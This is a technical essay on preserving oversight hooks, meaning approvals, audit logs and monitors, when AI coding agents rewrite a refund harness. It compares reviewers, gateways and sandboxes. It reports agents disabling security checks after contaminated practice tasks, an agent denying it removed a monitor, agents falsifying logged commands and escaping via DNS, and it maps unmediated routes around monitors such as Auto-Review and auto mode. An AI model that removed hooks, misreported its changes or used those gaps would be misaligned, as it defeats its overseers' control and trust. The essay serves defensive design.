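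A large enough λ would settle this case, because task scores can't go above 1. Rare routes need a much larger λ. If B misses only one record in a thousand, λ has to exceed 100 to cancel a lead of 0.10, and a penalty that large is in effect a hard condition. The Darwin Gödel Machine's version without markers scored 2.0 and the honest one scored 1.67, so a penalty of less than 0.33 points would not have changed their order.

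The hard condition removes B before the search compares any scores. Shah and Kathrotia write the whole search in this form:

maximise the expected task success of harness h, subject to: average token cost ≤ budget, and gate(h, h₀) = 1.

Here h₀ is the starting harness. The gate is 1 only if the changed code runs and h does no worse than before on a separate set of tasks. The gate doesn't cover oversight hooks, but a team can add the inventory to it.

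They also tried such a gate on software repairs, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent. A search with no gate produced a harness that solved 17 of 40 unseen tasks and used about 452,000 tokens per task. The harness from the gated search solved 16 and used about 47,000 tokens per task. The gated search rejected one of four proposed changes, a higher turn limit, which helped on the development tasks but did worse on the validation tasks and exceeded the token budget. The gated search needed 100 trial runs, compared with 24 for the ungated one. A difference of one task in 40 is too small to be meaningful, so in this experiment at least, the hard conditions did little to reduce performance.

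A module can pass a hard condition by luck if the test misses its violations, and this becomes more likely as a search tries more modules. In an earlier example, a module that skips its record on a route used in 1% of cases had a 13% chance of passing 200 random test refunds. If the search produces 20 such modules and tests each on its own requests, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%. The shop should therefore run the module the search selects on new requests before release, in addition to its targeted tests of each known route.

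### Small losses over many versions

Some teams will want to allow a small loss, since tests are noisy and a strict rule rejects good work. Suppose the rule is that each version must keep at least 99% of its parent's coverage. A search that uses the full allowance every time has, after 30 versions,

0.99^30 ≈ 0.74,

or 74% of the original coverage. Every step passed. If the rule compares each version with the reviewed baseline instead, coverage can never fall below 99%, and a second loss of 1% already fails. For payments and approvals the allowance should be zero anyway, but a team might accept 1% for a monitor that samples file reads.

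Comparing a version with its parent also misses inherited faults. If version 5 drops a record, version 6 lacks it too, so the check finds no difference, and the same is true of version 60. This would explain how early tampering could persist into a search's final agent, as Wang and colleagues found.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can also do damage together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one update adds Bob to a group of authorized users, and another stores the details of a bank account that the group may use. Together, the updates give Bob access to the account.

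Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of updates that were safe separately but unsafe together, in harnesses whose memory, prompts, skills and tools evolved automatically around the model Qwen3-32B. They considered a pair eligible only if the original harness and both single updates were safe and still did their job. On three safety benchmarks, they found 43 such pairs. The rate ranged from 1.5% of eligible pairs (19 of 1,243) to 18% (2 of 11). They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though every single update and every pair was safe.

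Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten updates make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. The shop only has to test the combination it plans to release, by running the whole new version, not just the latest change, against the reviewed baseline. This still reveals only the interactions that the test requests trigger.

### When the rules change

A search keeps an archive of earlier versions with their scores, and those scores go out of date when the rules change. If the shop lowers its approval limit from $100 to $50, every pass in the archive still reflects the old limit.

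Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly optimize small programs that must check permission before they act. A typical optimization saved the answer and checked again only when the permission's version number changed. This required fewer checks and passed every test. The researchers then introduced permissions that depend on a second permission. Someone can revoke the second without changing the first one's version number. The optimized programs kept acting on permissions that no longer existed.

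The tests now detected the fault, but that didn't stop the programs from running. In 22 of 48 runs, a search that ranked its archive by the old scores kept choosing an unsafe program, although each of those archives contained a correct one. When the researchers refreshed the scores and continued the search, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the same tests. On separately written tests, three of the 48 programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

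Another comparison, with 72 runs, separated the program that the search edits from the program that it deploys. Re-testing only the program being edited left 22 unsafe programs in use. Re-testing only the deployed program left none on the main tests and two on the separate ones. A search can therefore keep building on a version that has lost a hook, as long as it never lets that version handle real refunds. Rejecting every such version would throw away ideas that a later version might combine with working hooks.

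The team also has to decide what runs when every candidate fails. Many searches keep the current version if they reject all the new ones, which is sensible unless the current version is faulty. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed two repairs for each of 42 faulty programs. In 14 cases, the tests rejected both repairs and the current program. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original made all 14 safe. If the original also fails under the new rules, the remaining option is to pause. The shop could let employees issue refunds by hand until a version passes.

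Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program. With three other models, editing the faulty program left 14 of the 42 unsafe after six rounds, while editing the original left one. Most harnesses are messier than these small programs, which had a known correct original. Strict checking didn't remove the benefit of optimization. In the main experiment, searches with full checks from the start ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the checks.

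### The tasks that shape the search

An outsider can influence a search without access to its code by supplying the tasks it learns from. Roesner and Kohno gave three self-modifying coding agents a set of practice tasks that they could pass only by turning off a security check. The agents wrote this habit into their own tools or instructions, then turned off the check in unrelated work that didn't require it. For one of the three, the Darwin Gödel Machine, this worked only after the researchers edited an internal prompt that discourages benchmark-specific changes.

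After later practice on clean tasks, the contaminated agents still produced unsafe code in 28 to 30 of 30 trials. A general security benchmark hardly helped either. Only tasks designed with knowledge of the original contamination made a clear difference, and a team unaware of the contamination can't design them.

In one of the systems, a committee of three AI reviewers assessed each change and approved the unsafe instructions because they improved the score. Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer instructed to veto such changes. This reviewer approved the first unsafe change, on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and blocked the next. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the software enforces regardless of the score, which is again a hard condition.

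Oversight hooks could fail the same way even without an attacker. If practice tasks have no approver, an agent may learn to avoid the approval step and carry that habit into real work. The shop should give its practice tasks a stand-in approver and control who can edit them as strictly as it controls the tests.

### A written contract for each change

Several of these safeguards become easier to enforce if every change arrives with a short contract that a program can check. The change records that Gertler and colleagues propose could supply much of it. For the shop, a contract might read:

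```
change:          refund module, version 31
baseline:        version 12, signed by the head of finance
may change:      refund.py, retry settings
may not change:  hook files, tests, alert recipients, permissions
new effects:     none
hooks moved:     none
rules in force:  approval above $50, from June 1
```

The shop's program should fill in the baseline, the two lists and the rules, and the author should declare the rest. A program can then reject any change to a file outside the permitted list without judging whether the change was harmful. It can also apply Shah and Kathrotia's rule that a modified harness may never have wider access to files, the network or other programs than its parent had. The line about rules shows which stored results are out of date.

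A contract covers the changes the author planned, but the running system may differ. Gertler and colleagues want the change records compared with the running configuration. They would also store a hash of the full configuration when a run starts and record the configuration again when it ends. Numbering the entries makes missing ones detectable, and the system should record each change at the point where it takes effect.

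The comparison is necessary because an entry can be false from the start. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which AI agents broke into outside systems during a security evaluation. Some of those agents found ways to make the recorded command differ from the one that ran, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. The investigators did not establish that any agent had succeeded in altering an earlier entry.

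## Dividing review between AI and human reviewers

A new version of the refund module can keep to its contract and pass every test but still need careful review. Suppose it can now send customers free replacements, an action the hook inventory doesn't list. Only a reviewer who knows what the shop sells will ask whether sending a second $900 camera should need approval.

A record's meaning can also change while its fields stay the same. In the old module, `refund_done` meant the provider had paid. In a new version, it might mean the provider had accepted the request but could still decline it. If the provider's test mode never declines anything, every record in the tests will match a payment, so the tests won't reveal the change.

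Someone also has to judge any plausible reason for removing a hook, such as that the payment gateway already sends the monitor event.

An AI reviewer can read every change for a few cents, while human reviewers are slow and get tired. To divide the work between them, a team needs to know how many problems each misses and whether they miss the same ones.

### What to give the AI reviewer

AI reviewers are much better at finding a violation when they know the rule. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade, such as an insurance premium divided over a fixed 365 days. Without a written specification, the reviewers found some of these bugs in every run and others in none. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. In all five reviews, the AI objected to a sorting assumption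 instead and declared the function correct.

A missing approval is a similar kind of bug, because nothing in `refund_batch` indicates that a $900 refund needs one. The reviewer should therefore get the hook inventory, the diff against the signed baseline, and the test results from the independent build. The prompt can then include two questions about each row of the inventory: where does the new version write this record, and what could stop it from arriving?

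The AI reviewer also needs to read the rest of the repository and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a reviewer for pull requests. A GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had repository access and could run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

AI reviewers can open the right file and still miss the bug. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Across all ten models tested, only about 8% of the reviewers' steps ran code. A prompt for hook review could require the reviewer to run the module and show the resulting records.

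### Why the author's summary is not evidence

Coding agents usually submit a description with their code. The description may be wrong, as it was when one of OpenAI's agents denied removing a monitor. It can also influence the reviewer even when the code contradicts it. In one task that Yang and colleagues examined, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

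*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) measured this effect on eight models that looked for security flaws, changing only the text around the code. The text made the models more or less likely to flag code, but no better at telling flawed code from sound code. Three common review tools, including GitHub's Copilot code review, put the contributor's description into the same prompt as the code without separating them.

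Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who argue that human reviewers also tend to go along with the agent's own explanation if they read it. The analysis is based on public descriptions of how AI companies work, not on an experiment.

The simplest remedy is to have the reviewer read the change without the summary first, then check the summary's claims as a list. If the contract declares "hooks moved: none" but the diff shows that the monitor event has moved, the reviewer has found a false declaration as well as a changed hook. The reviewer should also see the author's reason for a removal at this second stage, because they have to evaluate it.

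### OpenAI's Auto-Review

Auto-Review is a second AI agent that answers in place of the user when OpenAI's Codex asks to act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) says the reviewer is a separate agent because Codex's own task gives it an incentive to treat the sandbox boundary as an obstacle.

In a sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-Review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped for user input after three.

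OpenAI also tested Auto-Review on artificial cases. The reviewer denied 99.3% of actions that came from prompt injection, in which text from a web page or file is meant to take over the agent. It denied 90.3% of overeager actions, which are closer to losing a hook because they include weakening security settings. Those rates date from April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4. After the October cases, OpenAI specifically instructed Auto-Review to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI had already expected the reviewer to block attempts to get around security measures.

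These instructions help only if the reviewer sees the attempt. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer does not run for actions that the sandbox already allows. If the sandbox allows Codex to edit the settings file that lists alert recipients, Codex can empty that list without triggering a review.

Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Code, called auto mode, has the same gap. One of its rules blocks the agent from disabling logging, but edits to files inside the project skip the reviewer because people can inspect them later, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. When auto mode reviews an action, it gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which made its verdicts worse in tests. Auto-Review gets the agent's visible updates but not its hidden reasoning.

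Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested it independently on requests that left the scope or risk of the job unclear. In that test, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. File edits that nobody reviewed account for part of the difference, but auto mode also missed 70% of the harmful actions that reached its classifier. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rate in everyday use is probably lower.

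A team that uses either product still needs to review the finished code, because file edits alone can remove a generated module's hooks.

### How many faults reviewers find

The main studies of AI code review measure how often reviewers find other faults, but none measures how often they find lost oversight hooks. Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench from 1,000 bugs that open-source developers had later confirmed. They gave AI reviewers the change that introduced each bug, without telling them that it contained one. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its five most important findings in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older.

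Results were up to 25.5% lower on two large private repositories, where finding more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. Reviewers also found fewer bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. The odds of finding a bug were about 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines. Those lines don't show a hook that should have been added elsewhere, so the 71.9% figure may be too high for hooks.

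Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used faults that had already passed a set of tests. They gave Claude 5.5 models 90 patches for Django, a web framework, and withheld the authors' messages. Stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 patches were wrong and 35 correct. These are some of the results:

| Reviewer | Effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Mean cost per review |
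|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

At low effort, Opus sometimes approved patches without any reasoning, including six of the wrong ones. Higher effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches. Some of those acceptances may be reasonable, because the original requests for 32 of the wrong patches may not have required what the stronger test checks. A hook inventory would remove much of that doubt by stating the requirement.

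The largest of these comparisons between people and an AI reviewer tested commands rather than code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than usual, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. Still, a person who is supposed to read every request may miss most of the dangerous ones.

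### Measuring reviewers with planted defects

These rates may not apply to the shop's own hooks, so it should measure its reviewers with seeded defects. It copies 200 changes that people have already checked carefully, plants one defect in each of 100 copies, and leaves the other 100 clean. Similarly, in sabotage evaluations of AI agents, researchers give an agent a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one and measure how often a monitor detects the harmful one.

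The invented results below cover four kinds of defect:

| Planted defect | Number planted | AI reviewer found | Human reviewer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed call to a hook | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Swallowed error from the log | 25 | 24 | 14 |
| Emptied list of alert recipients | 25 | 19 | 18 |
| Payment moved before the approval | 25 | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 70 |

The shop should run each altered module to confirm that the hook is really lost. It should also run its automated checks on the same modules, because a reviewer adds nothing by finding a removed call that the static checker already blocks. Reviewers should not know which changes contain defects, and they should have their usual time and material. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with faults planted in pull requests, also varied the order in which people saw the changes, which makes it easier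 to tell a difficult change from one that a tired reviewer read last.

A reviewer counts as having found a planted defect only if they name it. For example, rejecting a change over a variable name does not count as finding a missing record. Shen and colleagues checked the rejections in their study and found that in most of them the reviewer had named the fault that the stronger test exposed.

With 100 defects, a score of 90 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%. The figures for single rows are much less precise, but the score of 19 out of 25 for emptied recipients would be a good reason to check whether the reviewer receives the settings files.

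The clean changes measure false alarms. Suppose the AI reviewer flags ten of the 100 clean changes, and one in 100 of the shop's real changes has lost a hook. Out of 1,000 real changes, the reviewer would flag

10 × 0.90 = 9 with a lost hook, and 990 × 0.10 = 99 without one.

Only 9 of the 108 flagged changes, about 8%, would have a real problem. Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs. In their 2025 article, Trębacz and colleagues judge a finding by its expected value:

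P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If a lost hook costs the shop $900, a check costs $15 and a false alarm costs another $5 in lost patience, each flag is worth about $55 on average. The shop would gain by checking any finding with more than about a 2% chance of being right. For a style comment that saves only $20, the chance would have to exceed 80%. OpenAI deliberately let its general code reviewer miss some problems to keep false alarms low, which suits ordinary comments. Hook review should have its own instructions, with a lower threshold for reporting findings.

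Once the shop has used the misses to improve the reviewer's instructions, it needs new defects for the next measurement. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that planted attacks in records of coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another for the retest. Across both sets, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The shop should test a reviewer before relying on it. The Vanguard USA reported that the US agencies' practices for control incidents also call for testing control measures before deployment.

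### Defects that both reviewers miss

It is tempting to multiply the two miss rates. The AI reviewer misses 10 of the 100 planted defects and the person misses 30%, so if their errors were independent, they would together miss

10 × 0.30 = 3.

But the person's 70% is an average over all the defects, and the ones the AI misses may be harder for everyone. If the person finds only two of those ten, adding the person raises the number found from 90 to 92, not 97. The individual scores are the same whether the total is 92 or 97, so the shop has to compare the two reviewers defect by defect. With only ten AI misses, the comparison is rough, because two out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

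Published results show that AI and human reviewers miss some of the same bugs. In CRBugBench, developers had found about half of the bugs before the change was merged and half afterwards. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that the original reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed. Both the reviewers and Claude missed 17.9% of all the bugs, compared with about 14% if their errors had been independent. The benchmark includes only bugs that someone eventually found, so it leaves out any that neither the developers nor the AI would ever find.

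In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. The testers were therefore a weak second check mainly because they caught so little in general, rather than because they tended to miss the same commands as auto mode.

A second AI reviewer would be cheaper than a person, but its errors may overlap even more with those of the first. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 reviews at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time. Yang and colleagues combined three reviews of each change, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average detection from 57% to 61% at more than three times the cost. Using different models for the three reviews gave 60%. Asking a single reviewer for a more comprehensive list of findings gave 63% and cost slightly less than the original review, though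 the same request barely helped Claude Opus 5.

The shop's two reviewers may overlap less if they examine different evidence. The AI can compare the code with the inventory, while the head of finance tries to answer an auditor's likely questions using the records from a test run. Someone who has never seen the code may notice at once that `refund_done` appears before the money has moved. The head of finance should also reach a verdict before seeing the AI's, because a clean AI review may discourage a close look.

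### What must always reach a person

The published guidance agrees that people should keep the decisions with serious consequences. Yang and colleagues would allow fully automated review only for narrow changes where little can go wrong. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documentation warns that its monitor can miss problems and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. For a harness with oversight hooks, this could become a rule that a program applies. A change goes to a person if it:

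- removes, moves or weakens a hook, whatever reason the author gives
- changes the hook inventory, a recipient or the meaning of a record
- adds an effect, a credential or a call that the static checker cannot follow
- alters the code around an approval step
- draws an objection from the AI reviewer, or leaves it without a usable verdict.

The last condition covers a fault that occurred in Shen and colleagues' study, where the program could not read the verdict in 15 of the 810 reviews. The AI reviewer's approval should never override any of the other conditions. Otherwise, convincing the AI reviewer would be enough to get a hook removed.

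Some of these conditions depend on the AI reviewer as well as on fixed checks. A program can detect a new credential, but a person will see the change in the meaning of `refund_done` only if the AI reviewer notices it. The shop should therefore also send people a random sample of the changes that met none of the conditions.

Sending every change to people would avoid this problem only if they could read each one properly. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Many projects already fall behind on reviewing AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests received no review, and that people who did take part often steered the agent rather than checking its code independently.

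Suppose the shop merges 1,000 generated changes a month and a proper human review takes 20 minutes per change. Reviewing all of them would take 333 hours. If the rule selects 50 and the shop adds a random 2% of the other 950, people would review 69 changes, which would take 23 hours. One person could do that carefully alongside another job.

The sample is too small to protect the shop in any one month. If 1% of the unselected changes have lost a hook, the 19 sampled changes have only a 17% chance of including one. Over a year, a reviewer who finds 70% of the lost hooks in the samples would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one. Sampling can therefore show that the rule misses some defective changes, but it will not catch most of them.

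If the rule selects too many changes for human review, the shop should find out why before relaxing it. OpenAI similarly advises Auto-Review users to adjust the sandbox to allow routine safe work instead of teaching the reviewer to approve harmless requests. The shop could also return large mixed changes to the author to split, so that a person can review new approval code without reading 40 unrelated files.

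Asking for a decision about something specific also helps. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The difference suggests that people do not approve everything by habit, though they may just disagree with plans more often. The head of finance could receive a short question, such as "May the agent send replacements worth up to $900 without approval?", with the relevant code and test records attached.

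The shop can keep measuring these reviewers by occasionally adding a planted defect to their queue and blocking that change from release whatever they decide. If they start missing defects they used to find, the shop should reduce the queue or add another reviewer before it trusts further approvals.

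## Moving the hooks outside the generated code

The shop needs this testing and review because its coding agent can edit the code that contains the hooks. If the shop moves the hooks into a payment gateway that the agent can't edit, a rewrite of the refund module can't remove them, and most rewrites need much less review.

For this to work, the gateway has to be a reference monitor, the computer security term for a checking point between a program and the things it can affect. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties of a reference monitor. It is always invoked, so every effect passes through it (complete mediation). The program it checks can't alter it. The monitor is also small enough for people to verify, since everything now depends on it. The hooks in the original refund module were small, at four lines, but the batch route paid refunds without invoking them,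 and any rewrite could delete them.

### One refund through a gateway

After the move, the refund module has no hooks of its own:

```
def refund(request_id, order, amount, reason):
    return gateway.submit("refund", request_id, order, amount, reason)
```

The gateway runs as a separate process, under an account that the coding agent can't use. In simplified form, it does this:

```
on submit(call):
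    if not allowed(call):                     # policy check
        audit.write("refund_refused", call)
        return refused
    audit.write("refund_requested", call)     # an error here ends the call
    approver = None
    if call.amount > 100:
        approver = approvals.wait(call)       # records and stops a rejection
    result = provider.pay(call)               # release
    audit.write("refund_done", call, approver, result.id)
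    monitor.send("refund", call, result.id)
    return result
```

Suppose the module requests a $900 refund. The gateway first checks that the request has every required field, that this agent may issue refunds, that the request ID is new, and that no employee has already rejected a refund on the order. It then writes the request record. If the log is down, the call ends there and no refund is paid. Otherwise, the gateway shows the stored request to an employee, waits for a decision, and pays only if the employee accepts. It pays with a credential that the module has never had, then writes the outcome record and sends the monitor event.

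*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a much more elaborate policy check, a gateway that runs six checks on every tool call and stops at the first refusal. Five follow fixed rules, such as a limit on calls per second, and in the other a language model judges whether the call is dangerous. The fixed checks and the audit entry took 11.3 microseconds in total, while the model took about 358 milliseconds and could handle only one call at a time, or roughly 2.8 per second. On 101 test calls, the gateway blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the model, it blocked only 10 of the dangerous ones. A rule such as "above $100, ask an employee" doesn't require judging whether a call is dangerous, so the shop could leave the model out.

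Son's design could leave gaps in the audit log in two ways. The gateway refuses every call when its model is unavailable, but the published pseudocode writes no audit record for this kind of refusal, the only exception, although the text promises a record for every decision. The log would then not show what the agent attempted during an outage. The gateway also keeps new records in memory and saves them to disk later, because waiting for the disk would add about 1 millisecond to each decision. For refunds, the shop should accept that delay, since a power cut could otherwise erase the request record of a refund that the customer received.

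### What each placement sees

A gate can also sit in the agent's framework, which is closer to the agent than a gateway is, or further away, in the operating system or at the edge of a virtual machine.

| Placement | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent framework | Each tool call, the conversation and the agent's stated reason | What a tool or script does once it starts |
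| Separate gateway | Every request sent to it, with the fields the module supplies | Effects that take another route, and whatever the module leaves out |
| Operating system or virtual machine boundary | File and network operations, whatever code caused them | What an operation means and why the agent wanted it |

A wrapper in the same process as the module is also easy to get around. Son lists three ways that don't exploit any bug. The module can skip the call to the wrapper, replace the wrapper's checking function, or change a refusal to an acceptance before the rest of the program reads it. A coding agent can easily leave out the call by accident, as happened in the shop's batch route.

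*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives an example of what a wrapper can miss even when the agent does call it. A tool named `validate_patch` checks a code patch as it is supposed to, then silently deletes a system password file. The record of tool calls contains a harmless request and a normal result. AgentBouncer intercepts each system call, a request that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or use the network, before it takes effect. A language model judges the calls that no stored rule or earlier decision covers. In the example, AgentBouncer denied the deletion and let the agent finish its task. A competing defense that reacted to events after they happened recognized the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone.

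Across 340 attacks, AgentBouncer cut the success rate from 99.4% to 10.6%. It added 47 seconds per task, which is acceptable for a long coding job but not for a customer waiting in a chat. A system call also contains too little information to judge by itself, since the user may have asked for a file to be deleted. Joos and Pradel therefore give the model the user's task, the tool call and the agent's rationale, though the rationale could sway the model's verdict.

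KAIROS puts the gate at the edge of a small virtual machine that contains the whole agent. Tool calls, shell commands and agent-written scripts all reach the edge as the same kinds of file and network operations, so the agent cannot avoid the gate by switching from one to another. A proxy decrypts the web traffic so the monitor can read it. The checks add about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request.

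Hempel and colleagues guarantee that their design stops effects at the boundary if the isolation holds, but not that it correctly decides which ones to release. If the written policy doesn't settle a case, KAIROS can hold the effect, let the agent continue, and have a model or a person decide when more evidence is available. On a benchmark of attacks hidden in the material that agents read, agents under KAIROS completed 85.1% of harmless tasks. They completed only 42.7% when KAIROS instead refused every effect the policy didn't settle, and security didn't measurably improve.

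Holding effects this way can make a module's own records false. While KAIROS holds a request whose reply the agent doesn't need, it gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the module then records "email sent" and KAIROS later refuses the email, the log will show an email that was never sent. The gate should therefore write the outcome record, because it releases or refuses each request.

The most practical arrangement for the shop is a gateway that can interpret refund requests, combined with operating-system rules that prevent the module from making payments any other way.

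### SoundGate and Aegis

Khan built SoundGate to repair the faults he found in agent frameworks. It is a small separate program that enforces clauses B1 to B4, and every tool must wait for it to admit an effect. In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every violation he had measured in the six frameworks and still released approved effects. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, it refused no legitimate changes and added about 1 millisecond to each. It can admit about 12,000 effects per second while saving each admission to disk, far more than a shop would need.

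Khan also formally verified a mathematical model of SoundGate's admission core, the part that decides whether an effect may go ahead. Software checked the proofs and searched up to 75 million of the model's possible states for violations. The proofs don't cover the program that actually runs, so Khan ran the same 12 million operations through the program and the model and found no differences. By the 3/n rule, this gives 95% confidence that the two differ on fewer than about one in four million operations of the kind tested. Khan describes the comparison as evidence, not proof, that the program matches the model.

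All of SoundGate's guarantees depend on complete mediation, which means that every path to an effect must go through SoundGate. Khan makes whoever installs the gate responsible for meeting this condition. For network traffic, he provides two ways for the operating system's kernel to enforce it. Shared folders, shared memory and messages between programs on the same machine need separate restrictions. SoundGate also can't confirm that an acceptance came from the employee, so the shop has to protect the secret that authenticates decisions. Because the clauses only forbid things, a held refund could wait forever unless the shop sets a deadline.

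Aegis is a gate that intercepts tool calls in 14 agent frameworks and allows each call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. Nian and colleagues report that it adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. For the slowest 1% of calls, the delay was more than 23 milliseconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, which is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%.

Aegis also raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 benign calls. That is only six calls, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.6%. At 1.2%, Aegis would wrongly stop two or three of the shop's 200 refunds a day. The rate for refunds may well be different, because the test calls were things like database queries and file reads.

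Aegis's records reach the highest level on Nian and colleagues' integrity scale. They identify the component that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of agents that delegated the work. Aegis checks calls at the point where the model makes them, so it would probably check a batch of fifty refunds only once. The shop would still need a gate next to the payment provider.

### Counting the paths in Governed MCP

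Complete mediation is easy to claim without a careful count. Son's first paper on Governed MCP claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths from agents to the system. He withdrew the claim after a recount found 59 paths, of which the gateway mediated 43.

Governed MCP is part of Anima OS, an operating system that Son wrote for AI agents. For the recount, a program running inside Anima listed every direct route by which an agent can call on the system, together with whatever mechanism checks it:

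| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Read-only | Reaches no protected resource | Ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The gateway therefore mediates 73% of the paths, or 88% (43 of 49) without the ten that Son considers harmless. The other six ungated paths matter more than the percentage, because an agent needs only one to bypass the gateway. They are the system calls `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`. Judging by their names, they store and retrieve data and exchange messages, so an agent could use them to send a customer's details to someone else. Son plans to gate them in a later version and now claims complete mediation only for the first two rows of the table.

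Whether a path is harmless depends on what the team has to record. The read-only paths in Anima return information such as the list of available tools, so leaving them ungated seems reasonable. But in a hospital, a read-only path to patient files would need an audit record.

The recount also had limits. For each MCP tool, the program requested a verdict from the gateway without running the tool. This confirms that the gateway has a verdict for every tool, but not that an agent can't reach the tool without going through the gateway. For that, Son relies on the structure of the code, which doesn't expose the unchecked function to sandboxed agents. The count also leaves out indirect routes, such as a flaw in the kernel that contains the gateway. That kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, which is a lot to verify. By comparison, the prototype in *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) has a trusted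 core of about 1,500 lines.

A team can copy the useful part of Son's method without building an operating system. The team lists every route from the agent's environment to an effect and names the mechanism that checks each one. If a route has no such mechanism, someone has to justify leaving it open.

### Closing the other routes

Before the move, the shop had to check that every path through each new version of the code kept all five hooks in the inventory. With a gateway, it mainly has to check whether a refund can happen any other way. The original batch route would fail because `payments.refund` no longer has a working credential. A coding agent could rewrite it to submit fifty requests to the gateway in parallel. The gateway would record all fifty, pay the small ones, and hold the $900 refund for an employee.

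Whether the module can bypass the hooks also depends much less on its code. A static search for other routes is still useful, but the shop can block them by limiting the module's credentials and network access, which it needs to recheck only when they change.

Restricting the module's credentials is the stronger limit. The gateway should hold the only key that can issue refunds. If the module needs to look up past payments, it can have a separate key that can do only that. The shop also has to cancel the old key with the provider, because copies may survive in settings files, backups or the repository's history even after the key is deleted from the module.

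The network limit allows the module's machine to connect only to the gateway and a short list of other services. This helps if a working key leaks, provided none of those other services can pay customers or pass requests on. Routes that carry little data are easy to overlook. A firewall that blocks web traffic may still let through DNS requests, the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used DNS requests to contact an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

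The shop must also consider other ways an agent could achieve the same effect. Zheng and Yang point out that an agent could leak the same data through email, a web request, a browser, a shell command or another agent, so controlling one tool by name isn't enough. An agent that can't issue a refund might still be able to issue store credit or a discount code, or email someone in finance and ask them to make the payment.

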